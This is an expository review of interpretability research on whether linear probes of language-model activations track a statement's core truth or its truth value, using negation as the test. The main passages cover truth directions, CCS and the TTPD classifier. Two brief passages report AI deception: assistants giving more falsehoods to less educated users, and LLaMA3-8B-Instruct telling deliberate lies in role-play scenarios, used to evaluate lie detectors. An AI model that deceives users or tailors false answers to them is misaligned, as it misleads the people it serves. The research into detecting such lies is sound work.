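# Negation as a test of what language models represent: the topic of a statement or its truth

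## What negation can reveal about a model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers study to work out what the model represents about a sentence. Negation helps because adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true without changing its subject. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the activations that distinguishes "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia". The pattern may track truth, or it may track the association between Paris and France. The researcher can test this by adding "not" to each sentence. A pattern that tracks truth should group "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in Australia", while one that tracks the association should group it with "Paris is not in France".

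| Statement | Topic | Core truth (*c*) | Polarity (*p*) | Truth value (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | whether Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | whether Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | whether Paris is in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | whether Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A statement's affirmative core is the statement without any "not". Core truth is whether that core is true, and polarity is whether the full statement is affirmative or negated. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) code polarity and truth value as +1 or −1. If core truth is coded the same way, truth value (the last column) is core truth times polarity: *τ* = *c* × *p*. Core truth and truth value always agree in the affirmative rows, so affirmative sentences alone can't distinguish them,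 however many are used. They always disagree in the negated rows.

### Why "not" leaves the topic alone

Philosophers of language have argued that a sentence and its negation have the same subject matter. Hawke, Hornischer and Berto (2024) call this principle Negation Transparency in *Truth, topicality, and transparency*, where they treat the content of a sentence as a pair, made up of the conditions under which it is true and its subject matter. "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer", an example from Stephen Yablo's 2014 book *Aboutness*, are both about Jane and her profession but are true in opposite circumstances.

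A sentence and its negation have the same topic but are not true in the same circumstances, so neither a person nor a probing classifier can work out a sentence's truth conditions from its topic alone. In a chapter of *Topics of Thought* written with Hawke, Berto (2022) gives the example of an epidemiologist who hears a colleague say "it is not that it is not that…" several times over, followed by "either John is infected or not", and loses count of the negations. The epidemiologist knows what the remark was about but cannot tell whether it was a truism or a contradiction.

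Someone might object that "Jane is in Barcelona" and "Jane is not in Barcelona" have different topics, her being there and her not being there. If Ann lies by saying that Jane is in Barcelona, it can be misleading to report that she lied about Jane *not* being there. Hawke and colleagues reply that this depends on the conversation. If everyone knows that Jane fled to Madrid and that the authorities in Barcelona questioned Ann, the same report sounds natural, and it is hard to believe that the topic of Ann's sentence has changed. Similarly, "Patti Smith did not" seems to answer a different question from who won the 2018 Nobel prize in literature. Hawke and colleagues consider the answer merely unhelpful, since the same words work well as a retort to someone who has just said that she did.

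These replies seem good enough for sentences as plain as the four about Paris, but the test needs a "not" that denies the whole statement. Berto warns about scope, which is how much of a sentence "not" governs. For example, the negation of "Jane might be there" is "Jane cannot be there" rather than "Jane might not be there".

Topics can also be narrow or broad. In the narrow sense, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" have different topics because they answer different yes-or-no questions, so the table gives them separate entries. Both belong to the broader topic of where Paris is, much as Berto treats whether Jane is a lawyer as part of the topic of Jane's profession. Experiments on models mostly use even broader topics, with datasets that contain hundreds of statements about where cities are, all treated as one topic.

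### Activations and probes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which moves information between token positions, and a small network that works on each position separately. The layer adds its output to the existing vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation means the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer. Bürger and colleagues mainly study LLaMA3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. They read the activations at layer 12, where those of true and false statements are furthest apart.

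The choice of token also matters. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Paris" can't contain information about a later "not" or "France". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the full stop, after experiments that swapped activations between prompts had pointed to the end of the statement. At the last word, the strongest patterns sometimes reflected only the word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

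A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. A linear probe uses a direction, a vector θ of the same length as the activation **x**. It multiplies the two entry by entry and adds the products to get the score θ·**x**, and a high score counts as "true". Logistic regression finds θ by adjusting it until the scores best predict the labels. The difference-in-means method is cruder and needs no adjusting, since θ is just the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

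If such a probe works, researchers say that they have found a truth direction. The evidence may not justify that name, because it shows only that the direction separates the true sentences from the false ones in the probe's training set. Any other feature that coincides with truth in that set would separate them equally well.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so reversing its verdicts would give a flawless classifier. Accuracy can hide how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. If "not" shifts all negated activations in the same direction, a probe may label every negated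 statement "true", and so get half of them right, while still ranking them perfectly.

### Topic, core truth and truth value

A model's activations could represent a sentence's topic, its claim as true, or its core truth, meaning whether the sentence would be true without the negation. A model that represents only core truth might represent that Paris is in France just as strongly on reading "Paris is not in France" as on reading "Paris is in France", without representing whether the whole sentence is true.

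Marks and Tegmark discuss a feature of this sort, which they call "close association", such as the relation between Beijing and China. Such a feature would rise with truth in affirmative statements about cities and fall with it in negated ones. Association differs from core truth, since "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false despite the close association, but the two nearly coincide for statements about which country a city is in. The probability of the text behaves similarly. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to city statements correlated with their truth at 0.85 when they were affirmative and −0.63 when they were negated. For statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability is France.

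A researcher can train a probe only on affirmative statements within one broad topic, then test it on negated ones. The expected results differ depending on whether the probe detects a statement's topic or its truth.

| What the probe reads | AUROC on new affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Core truth | near 1 | near 0 |
| Truth value | near 1 | near 1 |
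| Core truth and truth value in equal parts | near 1 | about 0.5 |

The first row assumes a balanced dataset, in which each city and each country appears as often in true statements as in false ones. Knowing that a sentence is about Paris and Australia then doesn't help a probe rank it, with or without "not". So a probe that correctly sorts unfamiliar affirmative statements must be using more than their topic, and the remaining question is whether it tracks core truth or truth value.

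The last row is the awkward one, and it takes a little algebra. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation **a** of a statement as

**a** ≈ **μ** + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P

where **μ** is the average activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true for affirmative and negated statements alike. The polarity-sensitive truth direction **t**_P points from false to true for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones. Since *τ* = *c* × *p*, and *p* × *p* is always 1, the product *τp* is simply *c*:

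**a** ≈ **μ** + *τ* **t**_G + *c* **t**_P

In other words, **t**_P is a core-truth direction. Suppose a probe θ scores the activation, and let *g* = θ·**t**_G and *h* = θ·**t**_P. In affirmative statements *c* equals *τ*, so the score varies as *τ*(*g* + *h*). In negated statements *c* equals −*τ*, so it varies as *τ*(*g* − *h*). The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly when *g* is larger than *h*, and backwards when *h* is larger. When the two are about equal, true and false negated statements get about the same score and the AUROC falls to about 0.5, even though the probe is sensitive to both the truth of the statement and the truth of its core.

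Training on affirmative statements cannot correct the balance between *g* and *h*, because only their sum affects the score on those statements. A difference-in-means probe equals twice **t**_G + **t**_P, so *g* − *h* is twice the squared length of **t**_G minus twice the squared length of **t**_P. The probe therefore ranks true negated statements above false ones if **t**_G is longer at that layer of that model, and below them if **t**_P is longer. Bürger and colleagues found that the direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes the two directions and fails to separate true from false negated statements, and other probes have reversed the ranking. A score near 0.5 on negated statements therefore doesn't prove that a probe tracks only topic, and it has to be interpreted alongside the affirmative score.

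### What "commitment" can mean

In discussions of what models represent, "commitment" has at least three meanings: the truth value the model computes for a sentence, what the text asserts, and what the model itself goes on to accept, as shown by its answer to a later question or a conclusion it draws. The first is better called "truth value," which leaves "commitment" for the other two.

A statement's truth value doesn't depend on whether anyone asserts it. In "If Paris is in Australia, then Paris is south of the equator", the words "Paris is in Australia" keep their usual topic and are still false, but the writer does not assert them. Gottlob Frege distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true. Peter Geach later gave the name "the Frege point" to the observation that the same proposition can occur asserted or unasserted. Berto uses a related distinction, between a proposition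 and the attitudes people take to it. One person may believe that the markets will fall and another merely suppose it, but the content is the same.

A model's acceptance of a statement can also differ from the statement's truth value. Marks and Tegmark cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that AI assistants produce more falsehoods when the prompt includes the biography of a less educated user. The assistants may well represent the right answer internally but give a different one.

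Anyone who writes down the four statements about Paris without any context asserts all four, so comparing the table's rows cannot detect assertion. Acceptance presumably varies between rows, but in a model with ordinary knowledge of geography it should match truth value, so the rows cannot separate those two either. Simple negation directly tests whether an activation carries truth value or core truth. To test for commitment, a researcher has to add something that separates it from the facts, such as a premise that Paris is in Australia, an instruction to play a misinformed character, or further training on false documents.

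### Earlier versions of the test

The design is older than language models. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used it on people in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. Subjects saw simple sentences one term at a time ("A sparrow / is not / a vehicle") and indicated whether each was true, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response. When the sentences were affirmative, the false ones produced a more negative voltage roughly 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last term appeared. When the sentences were negated, the true ones did. "A sparrow is not a vehicle" produced this response even though it is true, because the response depended on whether the two nouns belonged together. In the table's terms, the voltage tracked core truth.

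Reaction times had already suggested something similar. People are slower to say "false" than "true" to affirmative sentences, but slower to say "true" to negated ones. Fischler and colleagues' preferred model of comprehension explains both results. In that model, the reader first takes in the supposition that a sparrow is a vehicle, checks it against memory, and then deals with the denial. Their subjects were judging the truth of the whole sentence, and a signal that tracks only the truth of the supposition at one moment is compatible with that judgement coming a little later. Likewise, if a probe of a single layer finds only the truth of the supposition, a later layer may still represent the truth of the whole sentence.

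In *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013) proposed how "not" should change a vector that represents a word's meaning. They divided the vector into a domain and a value. "Blue" and "red" share a domain, colour, but differ in value. "Not blue" should still be a colour, so negation should leave the domain unchanged and act on part of the value, reversing its sign and shrinking it by a factor *μ* between 0 and 1, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". They also showed that a simplified version of one existing family of models could not do this, because "not" would have to be a sign-flipping matrix to reverse the value and a matrix of zeros to leave the other word's grammatical behaviour unchanged.

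This was a specification for how vectors should behave, with no evidence that any trained model behaves that way. It anticipates the idea that the topic stays fixed while something else changes sign. The analogy is loose in one respect, since "not blue" could mean any other colour, whereas the negation of a false statement is true.

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, adapted the 1983 experiment to test BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that fills in a missing word from the words around it. She used the nouns that Fischler's group had listed to rebuild the sentences, 72 items of the form "A robin is (not) a bird/tree", and checked whether BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one. Both sizes of BERT she tested did so in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones. The larger model's top five completions for "A robin is not a"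 were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly.

On a small extra set of 16 items, from a later study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, the results depended on how natural the sentences were. Half of the pairs are natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT preferred the true completion for all of the natural negated sentences and none of the stilted ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger suspects that sentences like the natural ones were more common in the training data.

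She measured only the model's output, which limits what we can conclude from the zero. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so training a model to predict text does little to make it rate "tree" highly after "A robin is not a", even if its activations accurately represent the negation. BERT may be ignoring "not", or it may be taking "not" into account and still predicting the word that usually appears near "robin". Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at the activations.

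## Testing probes on negated statements they were not trained on

Researchers first looked for truth in activations using affirmative statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural network classifiers to predict, from a language model's activations, whether the statement the model had just processed was true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which have 32 layers each, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers between the 16th and the last. To keep the classifiers from relying on features specific to one topic, they trained on five topics at a time and tested on a sixth, where the classifiers were still highly accurate.

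Testing a probe on a topic held out of its training does not show whether it detects core truth or truth value. As Bürger and colleagues note, Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, for which the two always agree.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the classifier on kinds of statements it was not trained on. They found that it failed to generalise "in very basic ways", and Marks and Tegmark give statements containing "not" as the example. A method from Burns and colleagues that needs no true/false labels had similar problems. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to the shorter write-up, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued on conceptual grounds that even if language models have beliefs, methods like these are unlikely to measure them.

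These results are now historical, since the models are several generations old. They also don't establish why the classifier failed on negated statements. It might have been badly designed, its training data might have been too narrow, or the model might not have represented the truth of negated statements in any usable form.

### City, translation and number statements

For a cleaner test, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true statement and one false one about each large city, such as the false "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the false country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They then made a negated copy of the dataset by inserting "not". They did the same for 354 statements about what Spanish words mean.

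Two more datasets reverse the truth value without using "not". One contains statements of the form "x is larger than y" and the other "x is smaller than y", where x and y range from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. These 45 numbers form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, which is the size of each dataset, so every pair appears in both, true in one and false in the other. The topic is still which number is bigger, and "smaller" serves as the negation of "larger".

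Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on some of these datasets and tested them on others, using the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter LLaMA-2 models. They first subtracted each dataset's average activation, so a probe could not fail merely because "not" shifted all the negated activations together. The table gives the accuracy of their difference-in-means probes, where 0.5 is guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares these scores with a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements.

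| Training statements | Test statements | Wording-only baseline | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The top two rows give results for probes trained without the reversed form. In the 13B model, the city probe classified three quarters of the negated statements correctly, while the number probe misclassified almost every "smaller than" statement. The same method gave opposite results on two topics in the same model. In the notation introduced earlier, *g* seems to be larger than *h* for cities and much smaller than *h* for numbers.

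Using a larger model doesn't consistently improve transfer either. Going from 13B to 70B improved transfer to "smaller than" statements but worsened transfer to negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalise better in larger models on average, but most of the test sets in that average contain no negation. In the 7B model, the number statements clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared, so there was little sign of a truth direction for a probe to find.

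Their plots can also make probes seem to transfer better than they do. They plotted the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the directions in which the activations varied most. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two datasets in the 13B model, but in a common direction in the 70B model. Yet the 70B probe trained on "larger than" scored only 0.55 on "smaller than", so training on one dataset alone does not pick out the shared direction, even though it exists.

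### Training on statements together with their opposites

Accuracy is much higher in the bottom two rows, where the training data included both forms. Training on both should help because the core-truth part **t**_P cancels. Suppose a researcher pools affirmative and negated statements, with equal numbers of true and false ones in each. Among the true statements, core truth *c* is +1 for the affirmative half and −1 for the negated half, so its average is zero, as it is among the false statements. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones therefore leaves only 2**t**_G. Any other feature that rises with truth in one half and falls with it in the other also cancels, including association between a city and a country.

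Consistent with this, Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved average accuracy on new datasets, largely because the probes did better on negated statements about translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although neither kind resembles the statements in the other test sets and neither contains "not". Familiarity with the word "not" could explain the first improvement, but it is harder to explain the second that way.

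Training on negated statements does not always help. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why difference-in-means probes trained on cities and negated cities did poorly in the 70B model. These probes scored 0.99 on negated translations, so the poor results came from other test sets.

They also checked whether their probes were detecting how probable a text is. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. That tendency is strongest in the negated translations, so a probe that scores 0.96 or 0.99 on them is unlikely to be detecting probability.

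That reasoning rules out probability or association as the explanation for the probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. It does not rule them out for the 70B probe trained only on cities, whose score of 0.37 on negated cities is roughly what one might expect if it tracked either one. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that these datasets also cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe, because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial.

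### How much the wording gives away

A probe may succeed or fail because of patterns in the sentences that anyone could find without a language model. As a baseline to check for this, Garg trained ordinary text classifiers on the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each statement, then tested them on the same transfers as the probes.

Within the number datasets, this was enough to reach accuracies of 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A statement that begins with "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true, so the classifier only has to learn which number words come first in true statements. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on the same number dataset is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

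When tested on "smaller than", the wording-only classifier got every statement wrong. The 13B probe's score of 0.07 therefore has two possible explanations. The probe may be detecting whether the "larger than" version is true, which would be something like core truth, or it may only be detecting that the first number is big. Both would produce a score near zero because both ignore the difference between "larger" and "smaller", so this test cannot distinguish them. The 70B probe's score of 0.55 is well above the wording-only baseline but barely better than guessing.

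The baseline for negated cities is 0.35 because the negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the original with the label reversed. A classifier that has memorised the pair Paris and France as "true" will wrongly call "Paris is not in France" true. Garg's reported classifier combines many small decision trees, which can memorise pairs this way. When Garg trained and tested within the city dataset, where the pairs were unfamiliar and wording was no help, the classifier scored 0.46. A linear classifier, which had learned almost nothing from the training statements, scored 0.47 on the negated cities.

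Memorised pairs, like core truth, could explain scores below 0.5, and the 70B probe's 0.37 is at the upper end of the baseline's 95% interval (0.32 to 0.37). A difference between two averages can memorise less than a set of decision trees, so core truth or association is the more likely explanation. But Marks and Tegmark tested on the full negated dataset, which includes negations of statements used in training. Testing only on negated statements about cities absent from the probe's training data would show whether memorising is responsible. Memorising could only have lowered the 13B probe's score, so it can't explain why that score is as high as 0.75.

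For the two transfers where the baseline is at chance, Garg calculates how much of the available improvement the probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

For a probe trained on number statements and tested on translations, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. For one trained on both kinds of city statement and tested on negated translations, it reaches 0.98. Wording cannot account for these scores. The formula is not meaningful when the baseline is far below chance, so Garg compares the raw scores for the top two rows of the table.

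### When activations register "not" but the factuality probe ignores it

A probe can fail on negated statements because the model did not represent the "not", or because the "not" had no effect on whatever the probe reads. Singh, Goel and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Probing Negation in Language Models* (2023). They studied RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BERTNOT, which are encoder models, meaning that they process a whole sentence at once. BERTNOT is a version of BERT fine-tuned to avoid giving the same completion to a sentence and its negation.

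They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and trained a linear probe on 500 examples to detect "not". It was right about 98% of the time in all three models, even at the final layer. When they replaced "not" with a random string of three letters, accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%, so in general the probe was not just responding to an extra word. When they used "actually" instead, the BERTNOT probe still scored 81%, which makes this check less convincing.

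A linear probe could also tell, with an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.98, whether two adjacent sentences contradicted each other, as in "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO." The task only requires checking whether one sentence has a "not" that the other lacks, which takes no knowledge of NATO.

They then trained probes to judge whether a statement was true:

| Probe and training data | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
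|---|---|---|
| Linear, 7,000 affirmative | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Linear, 7,000 negated | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Linear, 7,000 of each | 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Non-linear, 7,000 of each | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.85 |

The top two rows are nearly mirror images. Each probe tracks the truth of the core statement, and adding "not" barely changes its output. Fine-tuning BERTNOT to change its answers after "not" did not change this pattern, which suggests that a model can learn to avoid a word after "not" without changing how it represents the statement's truth.

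The bottom two rows help interpret other experiments. Truth value is core truth times polarity, and a linear classifier that receives only those two can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A non-linear classifier can get all four right. The non-linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that the encoders had computed the truth value, because the probe could have computed it from core truth and polarity.

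This objection does not apply to Marks and Tegmark's results with pooled training data. If LLaMA-2's activations contained core truth and polarity but not their product, the average activations for true and false statements would have been roughly the same, and a probe built from their difference could not have scored 0.96 or 0.99 on a new topic. The larger LLaMA-2 models must have computed this product themselves, at least for simple statements.

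Singh and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data was inconsistent about whether "not" changes how a sentence should be completed. In separate documents, "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true, because they are about different boys. Training on such pairs can encourage a model to predict the same completion with or without "not". The completion must change only when the sentence is about something specific, like Germany, and the text doesn't mark which sentences those are. Singh and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by training a model. Averaging over all the tokens may also have diluted a truth value that the models stored at only one token. RoBERTa and DeBERTa date from 2019 and 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

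### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that Levinstein and Herrmann misidentified why probes fail to transfer to negated statements. Bao and colleagues think the probes are good enough, and that transfer fails when the model does not represent truth consistently across affirmative and negated statements.

They tested this on eight Llama models. For each of six topics (animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish translations and miscellaneous facts), they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference-in-means, a support vector machine (which separates true from false statements by the widest possible gap) and a non-linear network like Azaria and Mitchell's.

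In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe made little difference. These results are good evidence that the failures were not due to the classifiers being too simple.

The number of successes is less informative, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. As a control, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, removing what it had learned, and trained the four probes to separate true from false statements about animals. The non-linear probe scored 0.52 and the difference-in-means probe 0.58, against 1.0 with the real weights. Since probes can score above 0.5 on ordinary affirmative statements even when the model's weights are random, scoring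 above 0.5 on negated ones is weak evidence of a consistent truth direction. They averaged over three trials but used the same training statements each time, so the averages still depend partly on which statements the datasets happen to contain.

The rule also counts scores near 0.5 and scores near 0 as the same failure to generalise, but only a score near 0 suggests that the probe reads core truth.

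The choice of layer could also affect the results. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements, including negated ones, were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Although no probe was trained on negated statements, this choice used their labels and may favour layers where transfer works. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's on altered versions of statements, uses a stricter test. It chooses the layer using only the original statements and keeps that layer for the altered ones.

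Even with these reservations, the trend from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is probably real, since the results go from failure on every topic to success on every topic. But the experiment did not test the effect of the training data. All four probes were trained only on affirmative statements, which contain no information about the balance between *g* and *h*, so their tendency to agree is unsurprising. The gains from adding opposites show that changing the data has a clear effect within a single model. Levinstein and Herrmann's failure could reflect both a weaker representation of truth in older models and a training set that did not favor truth value over core truth.

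### Using negation pairs in place of labels

The method from Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), builds opposites into the training itself. It needs no true/false labels. A researcher supplies pairs of texts that cannot both be true and trains a linear probe to give each text a score between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that it is true. If the scores for a pair are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises

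(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that scored every statement 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term pushes the lower score in each pair towards 0. The total loss is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s and 0 for a pair scored 1 and 0. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still has to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true".

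Suppose each pair is a statement and its negation, as when Marks and Tegmark applied the method to their city statements. Both statements have the same core truth, so a probe that depends only on core truth gives them equal scores and can't satisfy the formula. The affirmative statement's score depends on *c*(*g* + *h*) and the negated statement's on *c*(*h* − *g*), which are exact opposites only when *h* is zero. The formula penalises any probe for which *h* is larger than *g*, so training on these pairs pushes the probe towards truth value without labels.

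However, a probe that detects only the word "not" would also satisfy the formula perfectly. It could score every affirmative statement 1 and every negated statement 0 without using any information about cities. Subtracting the average affirmative activation from each affirmative statement's activation, and the average negated activation from each negated one's, addresses this by removing any shift that "not" causes in all sentences alike. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that CCS generalised about as well as the methods that use labels.

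Burns and colleagues formed many of their pairs by adding "Yes" and "No" to the same statement. Training on such pairs does not connect "Cats are mammals" with "Cats are not mammals", so a probe might accept both. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measured how often this inconsistency occurs. They used pairs of harmful and harmless claims about social groups, and in one dataset of 625 pairs the two claims differed only by a negation. The harmful claim contained "not" in 52.8% of these pairs, so the word alone was nearly useless for telling harmful claims from harmless ones.

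One of their measures, the contradiction index, treats the scores as probabilities and gives the chance that the probe would classify both claims as true or both as false. If the "Yes" versions of two opposing claims score 0.85 and 0.88, and each "No" version scores one minus that, the index is 0.77. If the "Yes" versions score 0.92 and 0.14 instead, it is 0.20. A probe that scores everything 0.5 gets 0.5. Their other measure, polar consistency, compares how strongly the probe classifies one claim as true with how strongly it classifies the opposite claim as false. It is close to zero for a perfectly consistent probe, but also for one that scores everything the same, so it has to be read alongside the contradiction index.

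The method was tested on 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. A control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, whereas switching between pairs built only by negation and a mixture that included reworded pairs changed it by 0.07. The larger models evidently represent "not" as more than an arbitrary extra token. Instruction-tuned models had lower contradiction scores than base models.

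The probes separated harmful from harmless claims with an accuracy above 0.625 in only 52.4% of the larger models' layers and about 19% of the smaller models' layers. Where accuracy reached 0.75 in the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41, about what a probe would get by scoring one claim at 0.7 and its opposite at 0.3. A harmful stereotype is usually false and its denial usually true, so harm, truth and social acceptability all change together when "not" is added. The experiment therefore shows that negation affects the activations, but it doesn't show which of these properties the probes detect.

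### Why a good transfer score does not show use

Testing a probe on negated statements can show whether its direction tracks the truth of the statement without the negation, the truth of the full statement, or a mixture of the two. This works only if the wording doesn't reveal the label and the labels separate truth from properties that usually correlate with it. But the probe is a tool the researcher adds, not part of the model, and the model may not use the same direction when it produces an answer.

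RoBERTa is a clear example of a model that does not properly use information a probe can find in it. Singh and colleagues could detect "not" almost perfectly from its final layer, yet Kassner and Schütze had found in 2020 that it completes both "Germany is a member of" and "Germany is not a member of" with "NATO". Conversely, Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text classified truth poorly on many datasets, but adding the direction from one of these probes to LLaMA-2's activations was surprisingly effective at changing whether the model labeled a statement true.

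## How core truth and truth value are laid out across layers

A probe trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones correctly, at random or backwards, and researchers have found all three results within the LLaMA-2 family. Bürger and colleagues attribute the difference to the relative lengths of two directions in activation space. They approximate an activation **a** as **μ** + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P, where the general direction **t**_G carries the truth value *τ*, which "not" reverses, and the polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P carries core truth *τp*, which "not" leaves unchanged.

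### Fitting the two directions

Bürger and colleagues used the six topics that Bao and colleagues later reused. The topics range from 164 statements about animals to 1,496 about cities, and each has a second dataset of negated statements. Bürger and colleagues took the same number of statements from every dataset so that the large topics would not dominate.

They subtract each dataset's average activation, then choose **t**_G and **t**_P to minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. This is an ordinary least squares problem, which has an exact solution.

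With balanced data, the solution is just a matter of averages. Let **t**_A be half the difference between the average true and average false affirmative activation, and let **t**_N be the same for negated statements. Then

**t**_G = (**t**_A + **t**_N) / 2 and **t**_P = (**t**_A − **t**_N) / 2

In other words, **t**_G is what the affirmative and negated truth directions have in common, and **t**_P is half of the difference between them.

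The directions were fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth, with AUROC averaged over ten random samples of the training data. **t**_G scored close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. **t**_P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as a core-truth direction should.

They also checked whether two directions are enough. They averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each dataset, which leaves only variation related to truth. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, it took two components to explain a little over 60%, and these matched **t**_G and **t**_P with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 (1 means the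 same direction). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German did not produce a third large component.

The rest of the truth-related variance seems mostly topic-specific. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

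Researchers still use this method. In *Social Priors* (2026), a **t**_G fitted to statements about cities and translations, and to their negations, reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 in each of 15 models on 200 held-out statements. It ranked true statements above false ones well, but at a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of false statements, **t**_G identified only half of the true ones in the median model.

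### TTPD, a classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues turned **t**_G into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). To classify a statement, TTPD measures the statement's activation along **t**_G and a second direction, **p**, and feeds the two numbers into a logistic regression. Despite its name, TTPD does not use **t**_P. The direction **p** points from negated statements to affirmative ones, whether they are true or false. TTPD includes it because the best cut-off between true and false along **t**_G differs slightly between the two kinds of statement.

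They compared TTPD with three other classifiers, all trained on affirmative and negated statements:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

For the last column, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Bürger sorted its replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. Nearly all the lies came from scenarios that gave the character a reason to lie, so a classifier could do well by detecting the incentive. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the honest replies in those scenarios, but there were only six.

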